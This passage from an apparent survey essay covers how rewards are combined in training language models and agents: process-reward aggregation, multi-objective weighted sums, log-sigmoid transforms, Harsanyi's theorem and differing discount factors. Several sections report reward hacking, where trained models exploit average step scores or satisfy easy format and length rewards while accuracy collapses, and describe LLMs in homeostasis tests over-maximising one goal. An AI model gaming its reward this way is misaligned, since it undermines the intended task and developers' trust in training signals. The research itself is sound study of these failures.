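Gao and colleagues had used this idea in 2024. Their first fix subtracts a threshold from each score and replaces any positive result with 0. With a threshold of 0.8, the scores in the example become 0, 0 and −1.3, and the empty steps add nothing. Their second fix subtracts the next step's score from each step's score, so the intermediate terms cancel and the total stays bounded for any number of steps. Training with both fixes reached 31.44 per cent, slightly above the 30.58 per cent from training on final answers alone. Dividing by length was less reliable,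 because an answer with enough repetition could still outscore a correct one.

Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, derive a sum of step rewards from probability instead. For each step, h is the chance that the step is wrong, given that all earlier steps were right. By the chain rule, the chance that the whole answer is right is the product of (1 − h) over the steps. Each step's reward is log(1 − h), so the rewards add up to the logarithm of that product. No reward is above 0, so adding unnecessary steps can't raise the total.

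The product and the minimum can differ widely. If each of 50 steps has a 98 per cent chance of being right given that the earlier steps are right, the minimum is 0.98, but the product, which is the chance that the whole answer is right, is about 0.36. The product is better when the scores are conditional probabilities like these, though the minimum is exact when every step is known to be right or wrong.

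Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B without verified answers and tested it on six sets of problems. Average accuracy was 48.5 per cent with their rewards, 42.2 with PURE and 36.9 with an ordinary step scorer. Their largest lead over PURE was on AIME24, at 43.3 per cent against 26.6, but that test has only 30 questions. Training on the logarithm of an answer's chance of being right also changes the objective, because raising that chance from 0.1 to 1 per cent then adds as much reward as raising it from 10 to 100 per cent.

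The right rule depends on what a step's score measures. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) distinguishes scores of whether a step is correct from estimates of the chance that the model will reach the right answer from there. The product or the minimum suits the first kind. An estimate of eventual success already takes the earlier steps into account, so the last step's score is enough. In tests on picking the best of several answers, the last score did much better than the product or the minimum for scorers trained on estimates of eventual success, but worse for scorers trained on judgements of correctness.

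Even the average step score can work for choosing among finished answers. *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* (2025) reports that the average slightly outperformed the minimum, while the maximum did poorly. The average is less reliable as a training reward, because the model can learn to exploit it. In *Beyond Correctness* (2025), adding average step scores to the reward for final answers lowered the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 49.9 to 47.3 per cent. Using step scores only to filter the answers for training raised accuracy from 49.9 to as much as 51.7 per cent.

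*When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) describes a similar pattern in training agents to edit video. The process reward kept rising after update 30 while the outcome reward fell. The agents may have spent too many of their limited interactions on inspection and reflection, which the process reward encouraged. Lowering the process reward's weight to zero between updates 20 and 30 lessened the problem.

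### Paying for progress

Another approach, proposed in *Rewarding Progress* (2024), scores a step by how much it changes the chance of success. If that chance goes from 0.5 to 0.7, then to 0.2 and finally to 0.6, the three steps earn 0.2, −0.5 and 0.4. The intermediate values again cancel, so the scores add up to 0.1, the overall change. An empty step earns nothing. *From Correctness to Utility* (2026) reports steadier improvement from a related measure of progress. In the same comparison, training on ordinary step scores produced longer answers and lower accuracy.

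*Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) uses a stricter rule that credits a step only if it raises the model's confidence in the correct answer above every earlier level. This prevents a model from earning credit by repeatedly lowering and restoring that confidence. With the chances above, though, the last step earns nothing, because 0.6 is below the earlier peak of 0.7.

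### Errors that a later step corrects

Suppose a model makes a mistake, corrects it and reaches the right answer, with step scores of 0.9, −0.5, 0.9 and 0.9. The minimum is −0.5, the same as it would be without the correction. PURE also gives every step after the worst one a return of 0, so the correction earns no credit. This is a serious limitation for models that check and revise their work, and Cheng and colleagues list backtracking and verification among the behaviors that improve reasoning.

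Better labels solve only part of the problem. *Beyond the First Error* (2025) proposes marking a step as incorrect if it builds on an earlier error, and as correct if it repairs the error or starts a sound new approach. The correction then gets a good score, but the original mistake still sets the minimum score.

In *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026) propose taking the minimum over only the reasoning that supports the model's current conclusion, leaving out anything the model has retracted. They do not test this extension. Their experiments use the weakest-link rule to train a step scorer from final answers alone. The exact rule failed because the scorer learned to react only to the last step. A soft version, with the same form of weighting as PURE's, worked because every step kept some weight.

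Zhang and colleagues avoid the difficulty by defining reasoning as wrong only when it can no longer lead to the correct answer, so a mistake that the model can still repair does not count. During training with their rewards, phrases such as "let's check" became more frequent as accuracy rose.

The minimum also penalizes good work that comes before an error. In the three-step example, the two correct steps get the same return of −0.5 as the mistake. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Save the Good Prefix*, examined 3,000 wrong answers and found that 88 per cent began with at least one correct step. They also tested a model on the 30 questions of the AIME25 competition. On 8 questions, all 32 of the model's first attempts failed, but it reached a right answer by continuing from one of these correct beginnings. The continuations also gave it many more attempts, however. Their method uses the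 step scorer only to locate the first error, then gives the steps before it a fixed partial reward. It outperformed both training on final answers alone and earlier methods that used step scores.

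## Adding scores for different goals

Developers want answers that are helpful, harmless, factual and not too long, and they often have a separate reward model or automatic check for each goal. A single reward model for everything is an alternative, but *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) reports that models trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness did not consistently match models trained on one of them. Developers who keep the scores separate usually give each a fixed weight and add them up:

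score = w · helpfulness + (1 − w) · harmlessness.

The weights determine how much of a gain on one goal makes up for a loss on another. With w at 0.5, an extra point of helpfulness makes up for a lost point of harmlessness, however harmful the answer already is. Suppose answer X scores 6 for helpfulness and −3 for harmlessness, while answer Y scores 1 for both. The unweighted sums are 3 and 2, so training favours X despite its negative score for harmlessness.

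### Easy goals and hard goals

In *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained language models on mathematics problems using three rewards, each worth up to 1, for a correct answer, the required format and an acceptable length. With equal weights, a wrong answer that meets the format and length requirements scores 2, while a correct answer that meets neither scores 1. In one run, the total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 between training steps 35 and 40, while the accuracy reward fell from 0.258 to 0.090.

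An answer that meets all three requirements still scores highest, with 3. The model gets stuck because format and length are easier to learn. Once nearly all its answers are short, tidy and wrong, training has few right answers to reinforce. Yuan and colleagues therefore recalculate the weights during training, raising a goal's weight when its score lags behind the others, fluctuates or stops improving. For Qwen3-4B-Instruct, the average scores on three mathematics tests were:

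| Training | Accuracy | Format | Length | Average of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.9 | 25.6 | 56.4 | 46.0 |
| Fixed equal weights | 37.5 | 94.4 | 94.2 | 75.4 |
| Adaptive weights | 60.7 | 70.2 | 69.3 | 66.8 |

Fixed weights produced the best model by the plain average, although it solved fewer problems than the untrained one. Accuracy did not fall with DeepSeek-Math-7B-Base, where fixed weights raised it from 8.5 to 15.9 and adaptive weights raised it to 18.6. Equal weights are also a poor choice here, since a fixed weight above 2 for accuracy would rank every right answer above every wrong one. A drawback of adaptive weights is that the relative weight of each goal keeps changing, so the finished model does not maximise any single total.

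*C-MORAL* (2026) describes a similar failure in molecular design. Training with GRPO on the arithmetic mean of the rewards cut the success rate from 33.7 to 24.2 per cent, and doing the same with GDPO, a related method, cut it to 9.5 per cent. Non-linear ways of combining the rewards balanced them much better.

### What comparisons leave open

Comparison data do not determine the right exchange rate between scores for different goals. A point in the Bradley–Terry model measures how reliably annotators choose one answer over another, not how much the difference matters. If 95 per cent of them prefer the answer without a spelling mistake, it leads by 2.9 points on style. If only 75 per cent choose the safer answer over one that recommends a dangerous dose, because the rest miss the danger, the safer answer leads by 1.1 points on safety. If the safer answer is also the one with the spelling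 mistake, a plain sum ranks the dangerous answer higher.

The scores also contain an arbitrary constant for each prompt. This constant cancels out when a developer compares the summed scores of two answers to the same prompt, but not if the developer applies a nonlinear function to the scores before adding them.

Asking people to judge all the goals at once still leaves the score for each goal partly undetermined. In *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) let annotators also call two trajectories equal or incomparable, and extend the Bradley–Terry model to cover these answers. They prove that the comparisons can identify the sum of the goals' utilities, but the conflict between goals only up to an unknown factor. Suppose one trajectory leads another by 3 on the first goal and trails by 1 on the second, for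 a total lead of 2. A lead of 5 and a deficit of 3 give the same total, and can explain the same answers if the annotator is half as sensitive to conflict. If the learned conflict is half the true one, equal weights are unaffected, but weights of 0.9 and 0.1 on the learned scores are equivalent to weights of 0.7 and 0.3 on the true scores.

### The chance of being good on every goal

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, derive a scale from what training is meant to achieve. They call an answer good if an annotator would prefer it to a reference answer. The trained model should then write answer y with probability proportional to

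p₀(y) · P(y is good)^(1/β),

where p₀ is the original model's probability and β is the weight on drift. When β is 1, this is how the original model's answers are distributed once we keep only the good ones.

Training on a score s with a drift penalty leads to probabilities proportional to p₀(y) · e^(s(y)/β), the formula from which DPO starts. The two expressions match if s(y) = log P(y is good). Under the Bradley–Terry model, the chance that y beats the reference is σ(r(y) − r_ref), where r is the reward model's score, r_ref is the reference answer's score and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x). Hence

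s(y) = log σ(r(y) − r_ref).

Subtracting the reference score also removes the arbitrary constant. With several goals, the chance of being good on all of them is the product of the separate chances if the judgements are independent. Its logarithm is a sum:

log σ(r₁ − ref₁) + log σ(r₂ − ref₂) + …

The independence assumption is that, for a fixed prompt and answer, whether an annotator finds the answer good on one goal does not depend on the verdicts on the others. Helpfulness and harmlessness may still be correlated across answers. The assumption fails when one uncertain fact affects several goals. For example, an answer may recommend a dose that could be wrong, and a wrong dose would make the answer both useless and dangerous. If an answer has a 70 per cent chance of being good on each of two goals, independence implies a 49 per cent chance that it is good on both, but the true figure could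 be anywhere from 40 to 70 per cent. Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem for reasoning steps by making each step's probability conditional on the earlier steps. Separate reward models give only the probability for each goal alone.

With both reference scores at 0, the transformation reverses the order of X and Y:

| Answer | Scores | Raw sum | Chance of being good on both | Transformed sum |
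|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 6, −3 | 3 | 0.998 × 0.047 = 0.047 | −3.05 |
| Y | 1, 1 | 2 | 0.731 × 0.731 = 0.534 | −0.63 |

Raising X's harmlessness by another point would add 0.92 to its transformed sum, while raising its helpfulness by a point would add only 0.002. If an answer starts out matching the reference on both goals, even an unlimited gain in helpfulness can offset a loss of only 1.1 points of harmlessness.

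The transformed sum is still additive over goals, so raising harmlessness from −3 to 1 adds 2.74 whatever the helpfulness score is. The transformation gives each goal diminishing returns. Far below the reference, however, the curve is almost straight, so a point lost on one goal is still offset by about a point gained on the other. For example, scores of (−6, −2) and (−4, −4) give transformed sums of −8.13 and −8.04.

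### Tests on helpfulness and harmlessness

Wang and colleagues trained two small reward models on Anthropic's public comparisons, one on half of the about 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and the other on half of the about 42,000 harmlessness comparisons. They compared the transformed sum with weighted sums, trying values of w from 0.1 to 0.9 and reporting the best result. An answer won if a larger reward model, not used in training, scored it above the starting model's median answer on both goals.

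The transformed sum won more often, both in reinforcement learning and in picking the best of up to 191 answers. It did so even when the model had drifted little, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the requirement to do well on both goals. With more drift, the weighted sum also led to reward hacking, and its win rate fell. When models were trained separately on single goals, raw scores encouraged lists and stock advice to consult a professional, and the transformation reduced both. One reason is that raw scores keep rewarding tiny improvements. When β is 1, raising an answer's chance of beating the reference from 99 to 99.9 per cent multiplies its relative probability by about 10 under raw scores, but by only 1.01 under transformed ones.

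The test measured exactly what the transformed sum is designed to achieve, so the results support the method for developers who want every goal met, but they aren't evidence that developers should want this. Developers also have to set the trade-off through the references instead of the weights. If the reference is too low, the score levels off while answers are still poor, and if it is too high, the transformation has almost no effect. In tests on helpfulness alone, applying log σ with a reference of 0 for every prompt did worse than using raw scores. For both goals together, Wang and colleagues used the starting model's median score as the reference when picking among answers, but its 75th percentile for helpfulness in reinforcement learning. They concede that these choices are probably not optimal.

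### Each step, each run or the average

A concave function, such as log σ, flattens as the score rises. When an agent acts over many steps, a designer can apply such a function to each step's rewards, to each trajectory's totals or to the average totals over many trajectories. *It's a matter of timescale* (Mertens, Alegre and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with the example of workers exposed to a toxic substance.

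A smaller version has two workers and a hazardous job that takes two days a month. Harm is the square of the dose, so utility, which is minus the harm, is concave. There are three plans:

- Share: both work both days, and each gets a dose of 6 a day.
- Alternate: one works each day, for a dose of 10.
- Draw lots: a coin flip picks one worker for both days, and avoiding the handover cuts the daily dose to 9.

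| Plan | Harm from daily doses | Harm from monthly totals | Harm from average monthly totals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share | 144 | 288 | 288 |
| Alternate | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Draw lots | 162 | 324 | 162 |

Each column has a different best plan. Sharing is best if the danger is a high dose on one day, alternating if it is the month's total, and drawing lots if only the long-run average matters. If harm were proportional to dose, all three columns would show 24, 20 and 18, and drawing lots would always be best.

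In the experiment by Mertens and colleagues, three workers with different skills did three tasks for 30 days. Judging each day separately kept workers on the tasks that suited their skills. Judging monthly totals led to rotation that kept everyone near the monthly threshold, sometimes above the daily one. Judging long-run averages protected two workers and sacrificed the least experienced, as did a product of all three criteria. The harm curves were S-shaped, so extra exposure added little harm once a worker was far above the threshold. This shape favors sacrificing one worker, while a curve that keeps getting steeper would not.

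*AETDICE* (Kim, Suh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two goals and three actions, which return (9, 1), (4, 4) and (1, 9). Adding the logarithms of each trajectory's returns selects (4, 4), since 4 × 4 is more than 9 × 1. Adding the logarithms of the average returns instead selects a coin flip between the other two actions, which averages (5, 5). In a simulation with two groups of passengers, a taxi served both groups in every run under the first objective, but only one group per run, chosen at random, under the second.

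For a chatbot, the choice decides whether one user's harmful answer can be offset by another user's refusal. Suppose a model gives answer X half the time and refuses the other half, and a refusal scores (−3, 6). The model averages 1.5 on both goals. Applying log σ to those averages gives a total of −0.40, which beats Y's −0.63 even though every answer the model gives fails on one goal. Wang and colleagues instead apply the function to each answer, which gives this model −3.05.

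Both alternatives to a plain sum make learning harder. If the function applies to a trajectory's totals, the agent must remember what it has earned, as it must when maximising its highest reward. In the example from Kim and colleagues, an earlier reward of (2, 0) changes the best action from the one that earns (4, 4) to the one that earns (1, 9). If the function applies to averages, the agent must consider its whole policy to judge an action, and the best policy may have to be random.

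### Targets that should be met and not maximised

For some goals, more is eventually worse. A patient needs water and salt, but too much of either is dangerous. Biologists call keeping such quantities near a target homeostasis. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) formulates this task as minimising the expected distance between an agent's internal state and a set point. If two needs each have a target of 5, a plain sum is higher for (12, 0) than for (5, 5), at 12 against 10. The negative sum of squared distances from the targets is −74 for (12, 0) and 0 for (5, 5), so (5, 5) ranks higher.

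*From homeostasis to resource sharing* (Pihlakas, 2024) used simple grid worlds to test whether agents respect such targets. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) then tested language models in text-only versions. At each step, the model received its current measurements and a reward that already had the right shape, either falling on both sides of a target or showing diminishing returns.

Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta report in *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes* that two models largely succeeded at keeping one quantity near its target. With two quantities, both models often began well but then pushed one quantity far past its target, and one model increased its consumption at each step. With two goals that had diminishing returns, the models frequently maximised one and neglected the other. An explicit hint to balance the goals helped considerably but didn't prevent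 every failure.

Pihlakas and colleagues suggest that developers may have trained these models on linear sums of rewards, which make concentrating on one goal a good enough strategy. Their tests don't establish this, because the researchers didn't vary how the models were trained. They also consider that the models may instead have been copying their own recent actions. Homeostatic rewards also leave a safety problem unsolved, since an agent could take extreme measures to avoid ever missing its target.

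### Rubrics and limits

A rubric lists criteria for a good answer and assigns points to each. OpenAI's HealthBench, a 2025 test of medical answers, uses criteria written by doctors and worth between −10 and 10 points. A grading model checks which criteria an answer meets, and the score is the sum of their points divided by the highest possible sum.

An answer to a question about chest pain might earn 10 points for telling the patient to call an ambulance, 5 for explaining the possible causes, 3 for a clear layout and 3 for a kind tone. An answer that does everything except mention the ambulance would score 11 out of 21, more than the 10 for an answer that mentions only the ambulance. But a clear layout alone is worth almost nothing to a patient who doesn't call for help, so the constants in Keeney's calculation total less than 1, which means utility is not additive over the criteria.

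Raising the ambulance criterion to 12 points corrects the order, but its weight then has to exceed the sum of all the others. If several criteria are essential, the remaining ones soon have almost no influence. A simpler fix is to score the other criteria only if the answer meets the essential ones.

Zhou, Chen and He (2026) argue in *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization* that a single total is valid only if the goals are measurable, comparable, stable across contexts and legitimate to trade off against each other. A helpful answer should not make up for a violation of privacy, for example, so privacy should be a constraint wherever it applies. A constraint on an average still allows this kind of offsetting. If a developer limits only the average harm to 1 point per answer, 99 harmless answers can offset one with a harm of 100. A strict limit on every answer prevents this, but because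 the scores are uncertain, it may also make the model refuse many harmless requests.

A steep penalty near a threshold is a compromise. Kim and colleagues trained a simulated walking robot for efficiency, and it fell in 21.3 per cent of runs. When they added the logarithm of its safety margin to the objective, measured from how long and how far it stayed upright, the rate dropped to 1.7 per cent. The original objective had no safety term, so this comparison does not show that a logarithm works better than an ordinary weighted term.

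### When a plain sum is enough

A weighted sum turns several goals into a single ordinary reward, so standard training methods work without extra memory. The same policy is best whether the designer applies the weights to steps, trajectories or averages. The designer doesn't have to estimate a reference score for each prompt. With fixed weights, the objective stays the same throughout training and its slope never flattens, so a badly chosen reference can't stall learning.

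A weighted sum makes the trade-off between goals easy to state and adjust. *Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO* (2026) still used a weighted sum of helpfulness and harmlessness objectives, and varied the weight to show how much of one goal a model gives up for the other. Its more elaborate method helped when the system could pick the best of several answers, but with only one answer it could not outperform ordinary training on the weighted sum.

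A plain sum is also a good approximation when training changes the scores only a little, because any smooth curve is nearly straight over a short range. It becomes less reliable as the model drifts and the scores move further apart. A sum can also miss a balanced option. If three actions have returns (9, 1), (4, 4) and (1, 9), the weighted average of (4, 4) is always 4, while either (9, 1) or (1, 9) averages at least 5 at any weights, so no weighted sum selects (4, 4).

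## Adding up several people who discount the future differently

An agent that has to serve several people can combine their values in a weighted sum, just as it can combine several goals. The strongest argument for adding across people is a theorem John Harsanyi published in 1955, which derives the weighted sum from premises that don't assume one.

### From unanimity to a weighted sum

Harsanyi assumes that each person's preferences over gambles satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, and that the group's preferences satisfy them too. The remaining premise, Pareto indifference, is that the group is indifferent between two gambles whenever every person is. The conclusion, as Mongin (1994) states it, is that the group's utility is a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities plus a constant:

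u = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + b.

Pareto indifference alone allows zero or negative weights. The weights must all be positive if the group must also prefer one option to another whenever at least one person does and nobody else objects.

The proof uses the fact that people and group alike average over chance. Suppose Ann and Ben can each end up with a utility of 0 or 1. One coin flip gives both of them 1 or both of them 0. Another gives 1 to only one of them. Each person has an even chance of getting 1 either way, so both are indifferent, and the group must be too. Hence

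u(1, 1) + u(0, 0) = u(1, 0) + u(0, 1),

which is the four-outcome test with people as the parts. A similar comparison rules out diminishing returns. Ann is indifferent between a utility of ½ for certain and an even chance of 1 or 0. If nothing changes for Ben, the group must be indifferent as well, so it values Ann's ½ exactly halfway between her 0 and her 1.

### Fair chances and the scale of welfare

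Peter Diamond objected in 1967 to applying the independence axiom to a group. Suppose Ann and Ben need the same kidney, and the group thinks it equally good for either to get it. Independence implies that tossing a coin for the kidney is exactly as good as giving it to Ann. Diamond thought the coin toss was better because it gives Ben a fair chance.

One reply is to count unfairness as part of the outcome. If missing out without a chance makes Ben worse off by an extra 0.2, giving Ann the kidney outright totals 0.8 and the coin toss totals 1, so the coin toss also ranks higher by the sum. This works only if unfair treatment is bad for Ben. Someone who thinks unfairness matters even when it makes nobody worse off has to reject Pareto indifference instead.

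Amartya Sen and John Weymark accepted the mathematics of Harsanyi's theorem but denied that it supports utilitarianism, the view that overall good is the sum of people's well-being. A von Neumann–Morgenstern utility represents a ranking of gambles, and well-being might have a different scale. Suppose Ann's well-being can be 0, 25 or 100, and 25 for certain is as good for her as an even chance of 100 or 0. The square roots, 0, 5 and 10, then represent her ranking of gambles. The sum in Harsanyi's theorem uses these square roots, so raising Ann's well-being from 0 to 25 counts as much as raising it from 25 to 100.

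Greaves (2017), in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, replies that this objection assumes a precise scale of well-being that is independent of gambles. Greaves argues that before decision theory the word "well-being" did not refer to a single scale, so the dispute is about the meaning of a word. The designer of an agent can largely set the dispute aside, because if the agent is to satisfy Harsanyi's premises, the theorem determines which numbers to add, whatever they are called.

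The theorem does not determine how the designer should weight each person's utilities. Multiplying all of Ann's utilities by 10 leaves her preferences unchanged but gives her ten times the influence on an unweighted sum. Greaves accepts this criticism and concludes that the theorem supports at most a weighted form of utilitarianism.

### Giving priority to the worse off

A designer who wants to favour badly off people can add up a concave function of each person's value, such as its square root. The same gain then counts for more when it goes to someone worse off. Philosophers call this prioritarianism.

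*Welfarist Control Design* (Hall, Zhang et al., 2026) discusses an electricity grid that can't accept all the power from its customers' solar panels. Minimising the total power lost may mean accepting none of one household's power. Maximising the sum of the logarithms of each household's accepted power avoids this, because the logarithm falls without limit as that power approaches zero. Maximising a sum of concave functions, such as logarithms, is also safer than minimising a measure of inequality. Minimising the Gini index means choosing costs of 3 for each of two people over costs of 1 and 2, although this leaves both people worse off.

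When outcomes are uncertain, a concave sum of utilities can favour a plan that nobody prefers. Suppose plan A gives Ann and Ben a utility of 7 each, while plan B gives one of them 16 and the other 0, depending on a coin toss. Both expect 8 from plan B, so both prefer it, but a sufficiently concave sum ranks plan A higher.

| Rule | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of expected utilities | 14 | 16 |
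| Sum of square roots of final utilities | 5.29 | 4 |
| Sum of square roots of expected utilities | 5.29 | 5.66 |

Applying the square root to final utilities selects plan A, though both people prefer plan B. *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, a forum post about combining everyone's preferences in one AI system, warns that any alternative to a sum can lead to a choice that is bad for everyone. Applying the square root to expected utilities selects plan B but violates the independence axiom. Once the coin has landed, the result is worth 4 under the same rule, so the group would now prefer plan A.

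Overruling Ann and Ben is not obviously a mistake, because plan B is certain to leave one of them with nothing. As Greaves notes, people who value equality for its own sake have a principled reason to reject the rule that if everyone prefers one gamble to another, the group should too.

### Disagreement about probabilities

Harsanyi's theorem also assumes that everyone uses the same probabilities. Suppose Ann is 90 per cent sure that it will rain tomorrow, and Ben is 90 per cent sure that it won't. A bet adds 1 to the utility of whoever is right and subtracts 2 from the other's. Each expects to gain 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.7, so both want to bet, although the bet lowers the sum of their utilities by 1 whether or not it rains.

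Greaves reports an argument by Philippe Mongin and Claude d'Aspremont that people are sovereign over their tastes, but that their factual beliefs don't deserve the same deference. The group could therefore use the best available forecast and ignore an agreement that depends on bad forecasts.

Discount factors create a similar problem. Jackson and Yariv (2011) compare them to probabilities in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, because a discount factor spreads weight over dates much as a belief spreads it over possible states of the world. But impatience is often a matter of taste, and better forecasts can't settle disagreements about taste.

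### Work that never starts

*Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) gives an example with two objectives, which could belong to two people. Each day the agent either plays or works. A day of play has a reward of 0.5 and a discount factor of 0.5, and a day of work has a reward of 0.3 and a discount factor of 0.9. Playing forever is therefore worth 0.5/(1 − 0.5) = 1, and working forever is worth 0.3/(1 − 0.9) = 3.

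| Plan | Value from play | Value from work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play forever | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Work forever | 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Play once, then work | 0.50 | 2.70 | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then work | 0.75 | 2.43 | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and start work tomorrow. Playing today adds 0.5 to the total, and delaying the work subtracts 0.3. Seen from today, a second day of play would add only 0.25 and subtract 0.27.

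But the next day the agent faces the same choice, so it again prefers to play for one day and then work. It postpones work every day and so plays forever, which has the lowest value in the table. Neither objective alone would make the agent keep postponing work, since one always favours play and the other always favours work.

No Markov reward with a positive discount factor can reproduce the totals' ranking of these plans. Let p be the reward for play, γ the discount factor and W the value of working forever. If playing once is better than not playing, then p + γW > W. Multiplying both sides by γ and adding p gives

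p + γ(p + γW) > p + γW,

so playing twice must be better than playing once. In the table it is slightly worse.

### Why the discount factors must be equal

Pitis proves that the problem is general. Suppose each person has a Markov reward and a constant discount factor, and the group satisfies Harsanyi's premises and keeps to its plans as time passes. Then the group can have a Markov reward only if everyone has the same discount factor.

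The proof begins with Harsanyi's theorem, which makes the group's value a weighted sum at every step. Let person i have weight wᵢ today and wᵢ′ tomorrow, and let Vᵢ be the value to that person of everything from tomorrow onwards. Seen from today, the future contributes

w₁γ₁V₁ + w₂γ₂V₂ + …

to the group's value. Seen from tomorrow, it is worth w₁′V₁ + w₂′V₂ + …. To keep to its plans, the group must rank all possible futures in the same way on both days. If the futures are varied enough, the two sums can agree only if they differ by a common factor γ:

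wᵢγᵢ = γwᵢ′ for every person i.

With a Markov reward, the weights can depend only on the current state. If the agent returns to the same state tomorrow, as it does in the example, then wᵢ′ = wᵢ. Everyone with a non-zero weight must therefore have the discount factor γ. Letting γ vary from step to step doesn't help, because it still rescales everyone's weight by the same amount.

### Weights that change with time

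The equation also shows how to repair the sum. After each step, the agent multiplies each person's weight by that person's discount factor. Only the ratios between the weights matter, so the agent can rescale them all by the same factor. The agent has to remember one number per person, and the group's reward then depends on the history through those numbers.

In the example, the weight of play relative to work falls from 1 to 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, after the first day. A second day of play is then worth 0.28, less than the 0.3 lost by delaying work, so the agent starts work as planned.

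Economists had already found both the problem and this solution. Jackson and Yariv imagine a couple, Constantine and Patience, with daily discount factors of 0.5 and 0.8. If they add their utilities, 10 units each today is worth 20 and 15 units each tomorrow is worth 19.5, so they choose the 10. If both options are delayed by a day, the totals are 13 and 13.35, so they prefer to wait for the 15. When discount factors are spread evenly across a population, the sum of their utilities discounts hyperbolically, even though no individual does.

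Jackson and Yariv concluded that if a way of combining different time preferences respects unanimity, it must either follow one person or be time-inconsistent. Millner and Heal (2018), in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, showed that this conclusion also depends on assuming that the group ranks possible futures the same way at every date. A utilitarian group can be time-consistent if the weights it gives its members may change over time. It is time-consistent exactly when each person's weight is proportional to their starting weight times their discount factor raised to the number of periods elapsed, which is the same rule as Pitis's.

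In Jackson and Yariv's laboratory experiments, three quarters of the people who chose for a group showed a bias towards the present, and fewer than 2 per cent were time-consistent by Jackson and Yariv's definition. Discussing a later publication of this research, Millner and Heal object that participants never got the chance to revise a plan after part of it had happened. The choices are good evidence that people do not apply a single discount factor to a group, but not that they would abandon their plans.

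### The shrinking voice of the impatient

Under the repaired sum, the most patient person eventually has almost all the influence. In Pitis's example, the weight of play after ten days is 0.3 per cent of the weight of work.

Millner and Heal defend letting the weights change over time with a story about twin sisters, Ada and Bertha, who inherit equal shares of a fortune at 60. Ada is impatient and spends hers much faster. Ten years later, a planner who again gives the sisters equal weight would take some of Bertha's savings and hand them to Ada. Most people would find this unfair, since Ada has already enjoyed her share.

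But the weights depend only on how much time has passed, regardless of what each sister has received. Suppose Ada's annual discount factor is 0.8, Bertha's is 0.95, and a court case freezes the whole inheritance for ten years. Ada's weight falls to 18 per cent of Bertha's, although Ada has spent nothing. She has good reason to complain about this at 70, even though she would have cared little about it at 60.

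Old weights are harder to defend when the group's members change. In another of Millner and Heal's examples, a nation discovers enough oil to last for generations, and those alive in each period decide how much to extract. Millner and Heal predict, without recommending it, that each generation will probably weigh its own members' views afresh, whatever its predecessors planned. The issue matters to Pitis, who is considering AI systems that serve several generations.

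Pitis also discusses historical discounting, in which the past counts for less as it recedes. Impatient people can then keep some influence, but the group no longer reliably keeps to its plans. Suppose the relative weight of play settles at 0.3 instead of shrinking towards zero, and a day of play is now worth 1.2. Playing today adds 0.36 and loses 0.3 by delaying work, so the agent plays. Playing tomorrow as well would add 0.18 and lose 0.27, so the agent plans to start work then. The next day the numbers are the same, so it postpones work again.

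### A hotel and a step counter

In *Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences*, Bahmani, Paul and colleagues (2026) study how hard it is to maximise the sum of everyone's discounted rewards, as judged at the start. In their example, Alice and Bob own a hotel that earns each of them 3 million dollars a year. Expanding the hotel costs each of them 1 million in the year they expand, and raises their annual earnings to 6 million each from then on. Alice's discount factor is 2/3 and Bob's is 1/3, so Alice wants to expand at once and Bob never wants to.

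| Years before expanding | Total value, millions of dollars |
|---|---|
| 0 | 13.00 |
| 1 | 14.00 |
| 2 | 14.11 |
| 3 | 14.00 |
| Never | 13.50 |

The best plan is to wait exactly two years. An agent that started afresh with equal weights each year would always plan to wait two more, so it would never expand. An agent without any memory can get an expected total of 13.67, slightly better than 13.50, by expanding with probability ¼ each year.

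Bahmani and colleagues prove that an agent can always achieve the best total by looking only at the current state and the number of steps so far. This fits Pitis's repair, because with constant discount factors the step count determines all the weights. An algorithm can find such a plan in polynomial time if the discount factors are not too close together. A plan that looks only at the current state can achieve a lower total, and finding the best such plan is NP-hard, even for two people who always receive identical rewards.

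### Keeping one rule for every date

Other proposals keep the group's preferences the same at every date and give up a different condition. Mu, Pomatto and colleagues (2021), in *Monotone Additive Statistics*, consider a single reward that arrives at an uncertain time. They find the certain delay that each person considers just as good, and average these delays. Suppose a coin toss decides whether Constantine and Patience receive a reward now or in two days. Constantine considers this as good as a certain delay of 0.68 days, and Patience 0.89 days, so their equally weighted average is 0.78 days. The method respects unanimity, and adding the same delay to two options never changes which is better. However, the group no longer maximises expected discounted utility, and the method provides no way to add up a stream of rewards.

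In *Social discount rate*, Hayashi and Lombardi (2020) replace the usual unanimity condition with one they call consensus Pareto. Together with some standard axioms, this condition implies that the group chooses a single discount rate by a generalised form of median voting.

Using one discount factor for everyone is also the simplest option for a developer, but the rewards may then need new weights. In Pitis's example, the daily reward for play is higher than for work, so with any shared discount factor the agent plays forever, which is worth 1.00 on the original scale. If the developer doubles the reward for work, the agent works forever, which is worth 3.00. That is 6 per cent less than the best plan's 3.20, and the agent doesn't need memory to follow this plan.

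## Pooling annotators with the Bradley–Terry model

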